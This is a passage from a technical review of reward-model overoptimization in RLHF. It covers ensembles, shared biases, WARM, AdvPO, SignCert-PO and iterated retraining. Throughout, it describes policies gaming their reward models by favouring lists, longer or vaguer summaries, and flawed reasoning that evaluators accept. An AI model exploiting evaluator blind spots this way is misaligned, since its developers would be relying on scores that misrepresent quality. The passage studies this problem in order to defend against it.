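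That could have happened because the comparisons were all about equally informative, so they also compared disagreement with error directly. They trained one model on all the human data, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on a smaller set of labels sampled from those probabilities. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even the best ensemble's disagreement accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

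Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Each copy stays close to that model during fine-tuning, which is why fine-tuning needs few comparisons, but this also keeps the copies close to one another. They suggested pretraining several language models separately, and thought that ensembles with thousands of members might also work. They tested only one task and didn't train a policy against the ensemble, which left open how well ensembles work under optimization.

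### Five reward models from one pretrained model

Coste and colleagues ran that test with the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, an open simulation of RLHF. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of their proxy reward models had 44 million. The five members of an ensemble trained on identical data and differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting values of the reward head and the order of the examples. Because human annotators often disagree, they also repeated the experiments with 25 per cent of the labels reversed.

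The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The worst-case and variance-penalized scores showed no overoptimization, with or without the reversed labels. The plain mean did overoptimize when labels were noisy. All three combinations still ended with a higher gold reward than the average single reward model, by roughly 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

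The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative combinations reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the resulting policy had a considerably lower gold reward. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy, and four members did nearly as well as five. Fine-tuning a few more copies takes much less computation than pretraining a larger model, the other known way to reduce overoptimization. The extra copies still use memory and computation during training. Later work reduced both by letting members share weights or by averaging them into one model.

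In these experiments, when the policy trained on the mean score, the variance among the ensemble members nearly tripled during PPO with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and rose by a factor of about 2.5. The reward models were frozen, so the whole increase came from changes in the policy's responses. This is good evidence that disagreement within an ensemble can signal policy shift even though the ensemble reads only text. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1 and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20 per cent, because the policy avoided responses on which the members disagreed.

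### Varying the pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google investigated whether sharing a pretrained model makes ensemble members too similar. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. They grouped these into pretrain ensembles, whose five members have different pretraining seeds, and fine-tune ensembles, whose five members come from the same pretrained model.

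They used three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts, and in the dialogue task, it writes a helpful assistant's next reply. Both tasks have human comparisons. In the third task, XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes news articles, and the reward model estimates whether the article supports the summary.

The 25 reward models performed about equally on held-out comparisons. For TL;DR, those of the largest size averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8. They differed more when used for optimization. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Other models from the same pretraining seed scored them 2.63, and models from other seeds 2.35. When choosing the best of 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds agreed only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for models that shared a seed.

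The extra diversity made pretrain ensembles more useful. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same comparisons, scored the best of 64 summaries against a summary from the SFT policy. At the largest size, and with ensemble scores averaged, the win rate was 90 per cent for pretrain ensembles, 87.3 per cent for fine-tune ensembles and 85.3 per cent for single reward models. The rule for combining scores mattered less, with win rates for pretrain ensembles ranging from 88.3 per cent for the worst-case score to 90 per cent for the mean.

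Reinforcement learning showed a similar but less regular pattern. When Eisenstein and colleagues cut the KL penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.025 in the dialogue task, using the smallest reward models, the evaluator's average score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with single reward models, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of a fine-tune ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean of a pretrain ensemble. On TL;DR, with the largest reward models and the lowest KL weight, both kinds of ensemble scored about 2.36, well above the 1.73 of single models.

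Later evidence helps explain why the pretrained model matters so much. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. They scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word. Llama-based reward models tended to give higher scores to words for individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based ones to words for love and friendship. One developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same comparisons. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based one to variants of "Love".

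Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before training on preferences. It persisted when they trained their own reward models from both families on the same data with the same settings. Five reward models fine-tuned from Gemma would therefore probably all favour "Love", and their agreement would reflect their shared base model as much as the human comparisons they were trained on.

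### Lists, length and missing numbers

Policies with higher win rates could still exploit the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways the trained policies' writing differed sharply from both the reference policy's responses and the comparison data. They found five such differences and tracked them in policies trained with pretrain ensembles, the more diverse kind, and with each member alone.

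- In the dialogue task, the policy took to answering in lists. About 8 per cent of the responses in the comparison data had this format, among preferred and rejected ones alike. After training, the share was roughly 50 per cent for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- On TL;DR, summaries became twice as long under the ensemble. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, but even the preferred ones were much shorter than what the policy came to write.
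- The same summaries also copied more. The longest stretch of text that a summary shared with its post doubled in length, again after only a slight preference for copying in the data.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries quickly became shorter, with every member and with the ensemble.
- They also contained fewer numbers. A short, vague summary is less likely to contradict its article, so it scores well for factual consistency while telling the reader less.

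The preference for lists is the most puzzling, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. The ensemble members may have learned it from something that tends to accompany lists, or from pretraining. Using different pretraining seeds didn't remove it, but all five T5 models had the same architecture and were pretrained on text from the same corpus.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to where an ensemble's members disagree. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a model is nearly undecided between two answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. During training, a policy moves away from that boundary towards responses that all the reward models score highly. If the members all slightly prefer longer responses and extend that preference beyond the training data, their scores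 rise together and the variance stays low.

### Why the two papers reached different conclusions

The two papers' results agree more than their titles suggest. In both, ensembles beat single reward models, but reinforcement learning still overoptimized against ensembles of fine-tuned copies when the KL penalty was weak or absent. The papers differ mainly on whether an ensemble with a suitable penalty solves the problem.

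One reason is the source of the labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model chose the preferred response, and the researchers then reversed a quarter of the choices at random. Random reversals favour no particular kind of response, so they don't lead the ensemble's members to share a tendency to overrate length or lists. Human annotators have consistent biases, and every member trained on their choices can learn and exaggerate the same ones.

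The results also depend on how quality is measured. Coste and colleagues used the score of a gold reward model, which was itself trained on human preferences. If that model overrated long answers or lists, a policy that wrote more of them would have appeared to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem with their first evaluator, which was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was used to evaluate. When they switched to PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, they found that win rates in reinforcement learning fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The first evaluator had partly hidden this decline. PaLM 2 still gave only an overall verdict, and the researchers found the lists and the missing numbers by reading the responses and counting particular features.

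The more pessimistic conclusion therefore comes from the more realistic test. The earlier result still shows that ensembles work well against errors that differ between members, and that such errors explain much of the overoptimization in the gold-model design.

### Five lines that agree at 280 words

The length example shows how an ensemble can disagree more on unfamiliar text and still fail. Suppose five lines replace the single one, all giving a score of 0.63 at 40 words, with slopes of 1.10, 1.15, 1.20, 1.25 and 1.30. Different random seeds could easily produce such small differences. The lines are almost indistinguishable on the starting policy's responses. For a 30-word response and a 50-word one, they predict that people prefer the longer one between 55.5 and 56.5 per cent of the time.

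| Length in words | True reward | Mean score | Lowest score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 0.002 |
| 160 | 0.64 | 2.07 | 1.95 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 2.55 | 2.39 | 0.013 |
| 280 | −2.24 | 3.51 | 3.27 | 0.029 |

At 280 words the lowest score is 3.27, while the true reward is −2.24. The worst-case combination follows the line with slope 1.10, so it still rewards every extra word. Under a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005, it gives a mean length of 260 words instead of 280 and a true reward of −1.57 instead of −2.25. Raising the penalty weight by 9 per cent would have had the same effect with a single reward model.

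The variance grows with distance from the training data, as theory predicts. But a variance of 0.029 means a standard deviation of 0.17, while the mean score is wrong by 5.75, about 34 times as much. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling, the variance penalty lowers the score at 280 words by only 0.014. The penalized score would keep rising until responses reached about 24,000 words.

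A much larger λ would work. With λ = 200, the variance-penalized score equals the true reward minus 0.01 at every length, because in this example both the variance and the error grow with the square of the distance from 40 words. But the five scores alone aren't enough to work out that λ should be 200. The variance depends on how much the slopes differ, while the error depends on how sharply the true reward bends. If better training halved the differences between the slopes, the variance would fall to a quarter and the right λ would rise to 800, but the error at 280 words would stay the same.

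Whether disagreement is informative therefore depends on the cause of the error. If the reward models could match the truth but lack data, more comparisons reduce both the disagreement and the error. The straight lines cannot match the truth, so more comparisons only bring them closer to each other, and the ensemble becomes more confident without becoming more accurate at 280 words.

### The policy that a large ensemble leads to

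More members would not help the five lines either. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a general limit on what adding members can achieve. Let R_n be the mean score of n reward models, and r̄ the average score over all the reward models that the same training procedure could produce. As n grows, the true reward of the policy trained on R_n approaches that of the policy trained on r̄, and the average gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward, a large ensemble leads to a policy as good as one trained on the true reward. Otherwise, the policy is still in effect trained on a mistaken reward.

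The proof has two steps. First, if two rewards differ little on the reference policy's responses, the best policies for them have similar true rewards:

difference in true reward ≤ C × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (root-mean-square difference between the two rewards)

Second, R_n is an average of n independent draws, so its root-mean-square difference from r̄ falls as 1/√n. Averaging therefore reduces errors that vary from one training run to the next, but not errors that occur in every run, because those are part of r̄.

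The theorem assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution, for instance training runs with different seeds. The scores and the true reward must be bounded, and the policy must be the exact optimum π* of the reward with a KL penalty, which real training only approximates. The result covers only the mean, not the worst case or the variance penalty. The constant C can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute score and β the penalty weight. For B = 1 and β = 0.1 that is almost 5 billion, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful about an ensemble of five. It is useful because it identifies what a large ensemble converges to.

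Which biases r̄ keeps depends on what varies between the members. If only the fine-tuning seed varies, r̄ keeps every bias from the pretrained model. If the pretraining seed varies too, biases that depend on that seed average out, but those from the architecture, the text collection or the annotators remain. This fits the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, in which pretrain ensembles usually did better but still led to lists and long summaries. In the length example, if the members' slopes vary evenly around 1.2, r̄ is the line with slope 1.2. With a penalty weight of 0.005, averaging even a million such lines would still lead to 280-word responses.

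### Shared errors leave no trace in the scores

Developers can't find a shared error by inspecting the ensemble's scores more cleverly. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error on a response into a part c that all members share and a part u that is particular to the member. If these parts are independent of one another and u has the same variance for each of J members, then

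variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula. With five members and both variances equal to 1, the mean score's error has a variance of 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If the variance of the shared part rises to 10, the error variance rises to 10.2 and the expected disagreement stays at 0.8.

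Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other calculation on the scores can recover the shared part without outside evidence or further assumptions. Each score is the sum of true quality and error, so adding any amount h(x, y) to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If five reward models give lists an extra point, lists may really be better by a point, or all five models may overrate them by a point. The scores, and anything developers could compute from them, are the same in either case.

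In one of their tests, averaging the scores of four judges, which were reward models and similar models, reduced the variance of the error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent judges would have. They measured the errors against another model's scores, and noise in those scores makes the shared error look larger, so the true figure may be higher than 1.5. In a second test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems with known solutions. Together, the five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores, including taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement, did measurably better than the plain mean. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so small differences would have been hard to detect.

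Using different language models as evaluators allows more kinds of error to cancel, but some remain. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a run in which several models evaluated a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's. Late in training, it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the policy had found flawed reasoning patterns that most of the evaluators accepted.

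An ensemble of frozen reward models therefore detects only some changes in the policy. Its members read only text, so their average disagreement rises only when the policy moves to text on which they differ, as it did for Coste and colleagues. When the policy moves to text that they all misjudge in the same way, disagreement can stay level or fall. A variance penalty encourages this second kind of movement because, when the mean score overrates two responses equally, the penalty leaves the higher reward on the one that all the members overrate. To tell such a response from a good one, developers need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human comparisons of the current policy's responses.

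## 2024: cheaper estimates of the reward model's uncertainty

An ensemble of five full reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of one. At two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 gigabytes and five occupy 70. PPO also has to keep the policy, the reference policy and the value function in memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not run PPO with three full reward models based on Llama-7B, because that required loading all three. Developers could also use the same memory for one larger reward model, which Gao and colleagues had found harder to overoptimize. In 2024, several groups therefore tried to get most of an ensemble's benefit with little more memory and computation than one reward model needs.

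### Several heads on one encoder

Nearly all of a reward model's parameters belong to its encoder, the layers that compute h(x, y), and very few to its head. The cheapest kind of ensemble has one encoder and several heads with weights w_1, ..., w_k:

r_i(x, y) = w_i · h(x, y)

For Llama-7B, two extra heads add about 8,000 parameters, while two extra reward models would add 14 billion. The encoder processes each response only once, and training adjusts the encoder and all the heads together.

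Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave a reward model three heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion, all from Meta's OPT family. With a single reward model, gold reward rose and then fell during PPO, as usual. The three-headed model did better than the single model and about as well as three separate reward models. It also needed only one pass through the comparisons in training, while each separate model needed three.

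Heads on a shared encoder can disagree in a useful way. If the encoder stays fixed during training, each comparison changes a head only along the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. In directions where those vectors never differ, each head keeps its random starting weights, so the heads disagree there. But if the encoder leaves some feature of the text out of h(x, y), that feature can't affect any of the scores, so the heads can't disagree about it, though models with separate encoders might.

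### Small adapters trained to differ

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gives each ensemble member a slightly different encoder. It freezes a large weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, A has 32 rows and B has 32 columns, A and B together have 1.6 per cent as many entries as W. Each member needs only its own adapters and head.

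Zhang, Chen and colleagues built such an ensemble with three members. Adapters alone didn't turn the SFT model into a good reward model, so they first trained the whole encoder with three heads on one set of comparisons, then the adapters on another. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies' responses against a fixed baseline. In best-of-n sampling, the adapters did as well as three full reward models. In PPO, they did better than the shared encoder. On MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, the adapters scored 4.35 and the shared encoder 4.20, a difference little larger than the margins of error. Lowering the reward when members disagreed worked about as well as taking the mean, so the benefit seems to have come mostly from averaging.

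Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, suspected that the adapters were too alike. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so all members start with the same encoder. Their method, UP-RLHF, stacks the A matrices of all members into one tall matrix and adds a term to the training objective that increases

‖A‖_* / ‖A‖_F

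The numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far its rows extend in independent directions. The denominator, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by it keeps the ratio from growing just because the weights do. If two members have one row each, both of length 1, and the rows are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0 and the ratio is 1. If the rows are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the ratio is about 1.41. The term makes the members' weights differ but doesn't guarantee that their scores will differ.

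During reinforcement learning, UP-RLHF uses the reward

mean score − β₂ (u(x, y) − ū)

where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores, ū is its average over all responses so far, and β₂ is a weight. Zhai and colleagues add this to a KL penalty because they think the KL penalty is weakest on some of the worst responses. A poor response that the policy seldom writes may be no more likely under the policy than under the reference policy. Its KL penalty is then close to zero or even negative, so if the reward model overrates it, only the uncertainty term can lower its reward.

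They tested ensembles of five. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, with Llama2-7B, accuracy was 68.5 per cent for one fully trained reward model, 71.0 for an ensemble of ordinary adapters and 72.0 for an ensemble of adapters trained with the diversity term. On summaries, with a much smaller model, the diversity term made no difference to accuracy, but it made uncertainty rise gradually as the policy moved. With ordinary adapters, uncertainty rose steeply over the first 50 nats and then hardly separated good summaries from those of overoptimized policies.

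In the summarization task, using the diverse ensemble's mean score still led to clear overoptimization, but adding the uncertainty penalty removed it. UP-RLHF reached a higher gold reward on both tasks than RLHF with one fully trained reward model, while training only 1.25 per cent of the parameters with Llama2-7B. Zhai and colleagues did not compare it with an ensemble of full reward models. They say the penalty may also keep the policy from giving good responses that are only slightly unfamiliar.

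### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train several reward models and then merge them into one by averaging their weights:

φ = (φ_1 + ... + φ_k) / k

Here φ_i is the full list of member i's weights. Training the members still takes k runs, but reinforcement learning uses a single reward model. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model, but networks that start from the same pretrained model stay close enough during fine-tuning that blending their weights gives a network at least as accurate as the same blend of their accuracies. The members of WARM differ in the order of their data, in settings such as the learning rate and, in one variant, in which stage of supervised fine-tuning they start from. They can't differ in pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues had found to be the more useful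 kind of diversity.

Weight averaging also reduces the influence of rarely learned features more than score averaging does. In a simplified linear model where each training run learns a feature with probability p, a large ensemble that averages scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging the model weights makes it proportional to p², because both the encoder and the head have to carry the feature. If 90 per cent of runs learn one feature and 20 per cent learn another, the rarer feature gets 22 per cent as much weight as the common one in the ensemble, but only 5 per cent as much in WARM.

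This should help with errors that differ between runs, such as memorized labelling mistakes. When Ramé and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, an average of two models' weights reproduced fewer of the reversed labels than an average of their scores. It was also more accurate on summaries from other language models, by less than one percentage point. An error that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight. Ramé and colleagues give the example of reward models that all judge summaries mainly by length, and WARM would probably do the same. WARM also produces only one score, so it can't use disagreement between models to detect unfamiliar text.

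The main test of WARM used Google's PaLM models on Reddit summaries. A large PaLM model labelled the comparisons and later judged the trained policies. A policy trained with six averaged reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. Averaging ten models delayed the eventual decline in quality but did not raise the peak. With an ordinary ensemble, quality declined earlier and peaked lower than with WARM, though the ensemble had only two members to limit computation. WARM with two members also beat it. The best KL weight was lower for WARM than for a single reward model, so the policy could move further before quality fell.

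### Uncertainty from one reward model's embeddings

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty without training any additional reward model. They use the vector h(x, y), which they call the last-layer embedding, and compare it with the embeddings of the reward model's training data:

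U(x, y) = b √( h(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ h(x, y) )

M = λI + Σ h(x_i, y_i) h(x_i, y_i)ᵀ

The sum runs over every response in the comparisons, chosen and rejected. If h has d entries, each product h hᵀ is a d × d matrix, and M shows how strongly the training embeddings extend in each direction. M is like a covariance matrix, except that the mean is not subtracted and the sum is not divided by the number of examples. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that ensures M has an inverse. The number b sets the width of the interval and grows with the confidence that developers want. Developers can compute M⁻¹ once, before reinforcement learning. Computing U then takes about d² multiplications per response, or 17 million for d = 4,096, which is far less computation than one pass through a second reward model.

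Zhang, Ton and colleagues argue that the head is the weak part of a reward model. The encoder learned general features from a huge amount of text, while the head learned only from the comparisons. Other researchers had found that retraining just the last layer of a network on better data can remove its reliance on misleading features. Under idealized assumptions, including an infinitely wide network, Zhang, Ton and colleagues derive a bound that holds with high probability:

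|true reward − score| ≤ U(x, y) + constant

The constant is an upper limit on the error that comes from the embedding. The method drops it when comparing responses because it is the same for all of them, but the actual errors can still differ from one response to another.

### Features that the embedding represents or ignores

In an invented example, the embedding has two entries, one measuring detail and the other the use of lists. Across 2,000 training responses, the entries are uncorrelated and both average zero, with standard deviations of 1 for detail and 0.1 for lists. With λ = 1, M has 2,001 (detail) and 21 (lists) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let b = 1.

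| Response | Embedding (detail, lists) | U |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 0.1) | 0.03 |
| Much more detailed | (3, 0.1) | 0.07 |
| Mostly lists | (1, 2) | 0.44 |
| Ordinary, but cites an invented source | (1, 0.1) | 0.03 |

The very detailed response and the one made of lists are about equally far from the ordinary response. Only the one made of lists gets a wide interval, because the training responses vary widely in detail but hardly at all in their use of lists. The response with the invented source has the same embedding as the ordinary one, so it gets the same score and the same narrow interval. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case where a flawed evaluator gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

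U can also be too small in a direction that the embedding does represent. Suppose half the comparisons have two French responses and the other half have two English ones. M then contains plenty of both languages. But the training loss depends only on the difference between the two responses in a pair, so the head has learned nothing about whether people like a French answer to an English question. If the policy starts to switch languages, its reward could get a narrow interval even though no comparison tested whether people prefer the switch.

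In the length example, U has an advantage over ensemble disagreement. If all five straight lines had the same slope, the ensemble would show no disagreement at any length, but U would still be 24 times as large at 280 words as at 40, because it depends on where the training data lie. With 10,000 training responses and b = 1, though, U would be only 0.24 at 280 words, where the score is wrong by 5.75. More data would shrink U further without reducing the error. For curves that can match the true reward, the square of U grows by the same factor as the excess loss. U is therefore a much better measure of a shortage of data than of a wrong model.

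### Training against the worst plausible head

Their training method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), uses the interval to choose a pessimistic reward. It considers every head w′ close enough to the trained head w, meaning that

(w′ − w)ᵀ M (w′ − w) ≤ b²

and trains the policy on the one that is worst for it. "Worst" means the smallest lead over a set of reference responses, such as good answers by people or answers from the SFT policy. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The worst head is

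w′ = w − b M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

and the policy's lead over the references shrinks from w · g to

w · g − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The method then subtracts the usual KL penalty as well. The method is less pessimistic than subtracting U from each response's reward, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average g.

If the policy in the two-entry example moves towards lists, the worst head lowers the weight on lists by 0.22. If the policy moves towards more detail, the worst head lowers the weight on detail by only 0.02. The worst head would therefore cancel a learned preference of 0.2 for lists but hardly change an equal preference for detail, a distinction that a KL penalty can't make.

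AdvPO responds to policy shift because g changes with the policy, and the reward for a given response changes with g. But the encoder and M stay fixed during reinforcement learning, so a change in the policy affects the reward only if the encoder represents it. R2M, by contrast, takes the policy's own hidden states as input.

When the reward model is linear in length, the result depends heavily on the reference responses. With 10,000 training responses, the worst slope is 1.2 − 0.1b once the policy writes more than the references do. If the references average 40 words, the policy never gets past 40 words when b is above 12. When b is below 12, the slope stays positive and training still pushes towards ever longer responses. With references of 100 words and b above 12, the policy settles at 100, the best length. AdvPO succeeds in this case because someone supplied good references, since the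 uncertainty estimate does not help locate the best length.

### AdvPO against PPO and ensembles

Zhang, Ton and colleagues first checked whether U follows the reward model's error. They trained policies and proxy reward models based on Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries (TL;DR), and used 13-billion-parameter gold models. As PPO widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, U rose in both tasks. They also tested the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, similar in total size to the single proxy model. It followed the gap less well and did not rise steadily with it on TL;DR. Five such models did no better. In runs without a KL penalty, PPO overoptimized on both datasets, while AdvPO stayed closer to the SFT policy and kept a high gold reward.

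They then trained on human comparisons, with a KL weight of 0.05 for all methods. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and three people voted when the two judgements conflicted or GPT-4 rated the pair a tie. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses as percentages; the rest are ties.

| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue: wins / losses | TL;DR: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
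| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| Five LoRA adapters | 65.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 16 |
| U subtracted from each reward | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

On TL;DR, much of AdvPO's advantage came from the reference responses. Its lead over PPO fell from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO used them too. The tests used only 100 prompts for TL;DR and 200 for dialogue, and AdvPO's lead over this version of PPO is less than two standard errors on either dataset. The five-adapter baseline was the better of two versions, one of which followed Zhai and colleagues' method. The study did not train a policy against an ensemble of 7-billion-parameter reward models, so the results show that AdvPO beats ensembles of similar total size but don't establish that it can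 replace an ensemble of full-size models.

### A comparison in 2026

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared AdvPO with BSPO, with their own method, SignCert-PO, and with an ensemble of three smaller reward models. All four methods used Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The figures are percentage win rates against reference responses. A gold reward model judged the two smallest policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the larger ones.

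| Task and policy | SFT | Dr.GRPO alone | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
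| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

AdvPO beat the ensemble in four of the six settings. It helped a great deal with the smallest Pythia model, made no difference with Qwen 3B on TL;DR and made results worse with Qwen 1.5B. On AlpacaFarm it prevented most of the damage from training but left the policy only about as good as it was before. Many of the entries for the ensemble, BSPO and AdvPO come from a single run, so small differences mean little. Although AdvPO is described as "lightweight", each training step took 45 to 53 per cent longer than with Dr.GRPO alone, while the ensemble of small models added almost no time.

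Ono and colleagues raise two objections to AdvPO. It needs the reward model's training data to compute M, and developers who use somebody else's reward model often don't have that data. They also argue that because AdvPO uses one worst head for all responses, it is equally pessimistic about reliable and unreliable scores. This is slightly overstated, because the size of the correction depends on each response's embedding. In the example with two entries, a response full of lists loses far more than an ordinary one. But training makes a response more likely if its score is above the group average and less likely if it is below, and the correction doesn't depend on how close the score is to that average.

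SignCert-PO works with this decision directly. For each response, it computes the smallest change to the head's weights that would move the score to the other side of the group average:

Δ = |score − group average| / ‖h(x, y) − average h in the group‖

It then multiplies the response's effect on the policy by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold. Suppose a response scores 0.5 above average and ε is 0.1. If its embedding lies 2 units from the group's average, Δ is 0.25 and the response keeps 60 per cent of its effect. At 10 units, Δ is 0.05 and the factor is −1, so training makes the response less likely instead of more. The method needs no training data, but it no longer measures whether a text is unfamiliar to the reward model. It also still treats two responses with the same embedding the same way.

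With Pythia 1B, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50 per cent under Dr.GRPO alone and stayed around 60 per cent under SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO's final gold reward was also higher than Dr.GRPO's peak, so stopping Dr.GRPO early would not have matched it. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With a KL weight of 0.005 or 0.01 it improved on Dr.GRPO, but with a weight of 0.001 the gold reward collapsed under both methods.

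## 2022 to 2025: retraining the reward model for the policy as it now is

The methods described so far give the reward model no new information once reinforcement learning has begun. A more direct remedy, called iterated or online RLHF, is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Developers have the current policy generate new responses, ask people to compare them, retrain the reward model on the comparisons, and continue training the policy. This approach is as old as the KL penalty. In one version of their method, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting new samples during training and periodically retrained the reward model.

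### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) provide an early large example in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores and attributed this to a lack of data, since the starting model seldom writes responses that good. A policy trained for high scores writes many such responses, so they put their trained 52-billion-parameter policies into a chat interface where crowdworkers chose between two responses at each turn. They mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks.

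To check that the benefit did not come just from more data, they trained two reward models on datasets of equal size. One dataset held about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. The other held about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of responses that an earlier reward model had picked from several samples, and 15,000 of the trained policies' responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. One weakness of the test is that the newer comparisons came from later in the project, when the crowdworkers had probably improved.

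Even after retraining, the reward model's predictions did not match crowdworkers' ratings of the later policies during training. The comparisons also became harder. The final reward model agreed with people on 74 per cent of comparisons from the starting model, 70 per cent of those from the picked responses and 67 per cent of those from the trained policies.

Each round requires new labels, computation and time. Collecting 22,000 comparisons from the trained policies took five weeks. Bai and colleagues also trained new models in every round instead of continuing to train the old ones. They had to wait for the crowdworkers, and the reward model still stayed fixed during each reinforcement learning run, as in ordinary RLHF. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, so comparisons between them teach the reward model less. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by showing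 crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the procedure with significant gains in Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2, while *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls it effective but "expensive and time-consuming".

### How much k rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k, so the gold reward is

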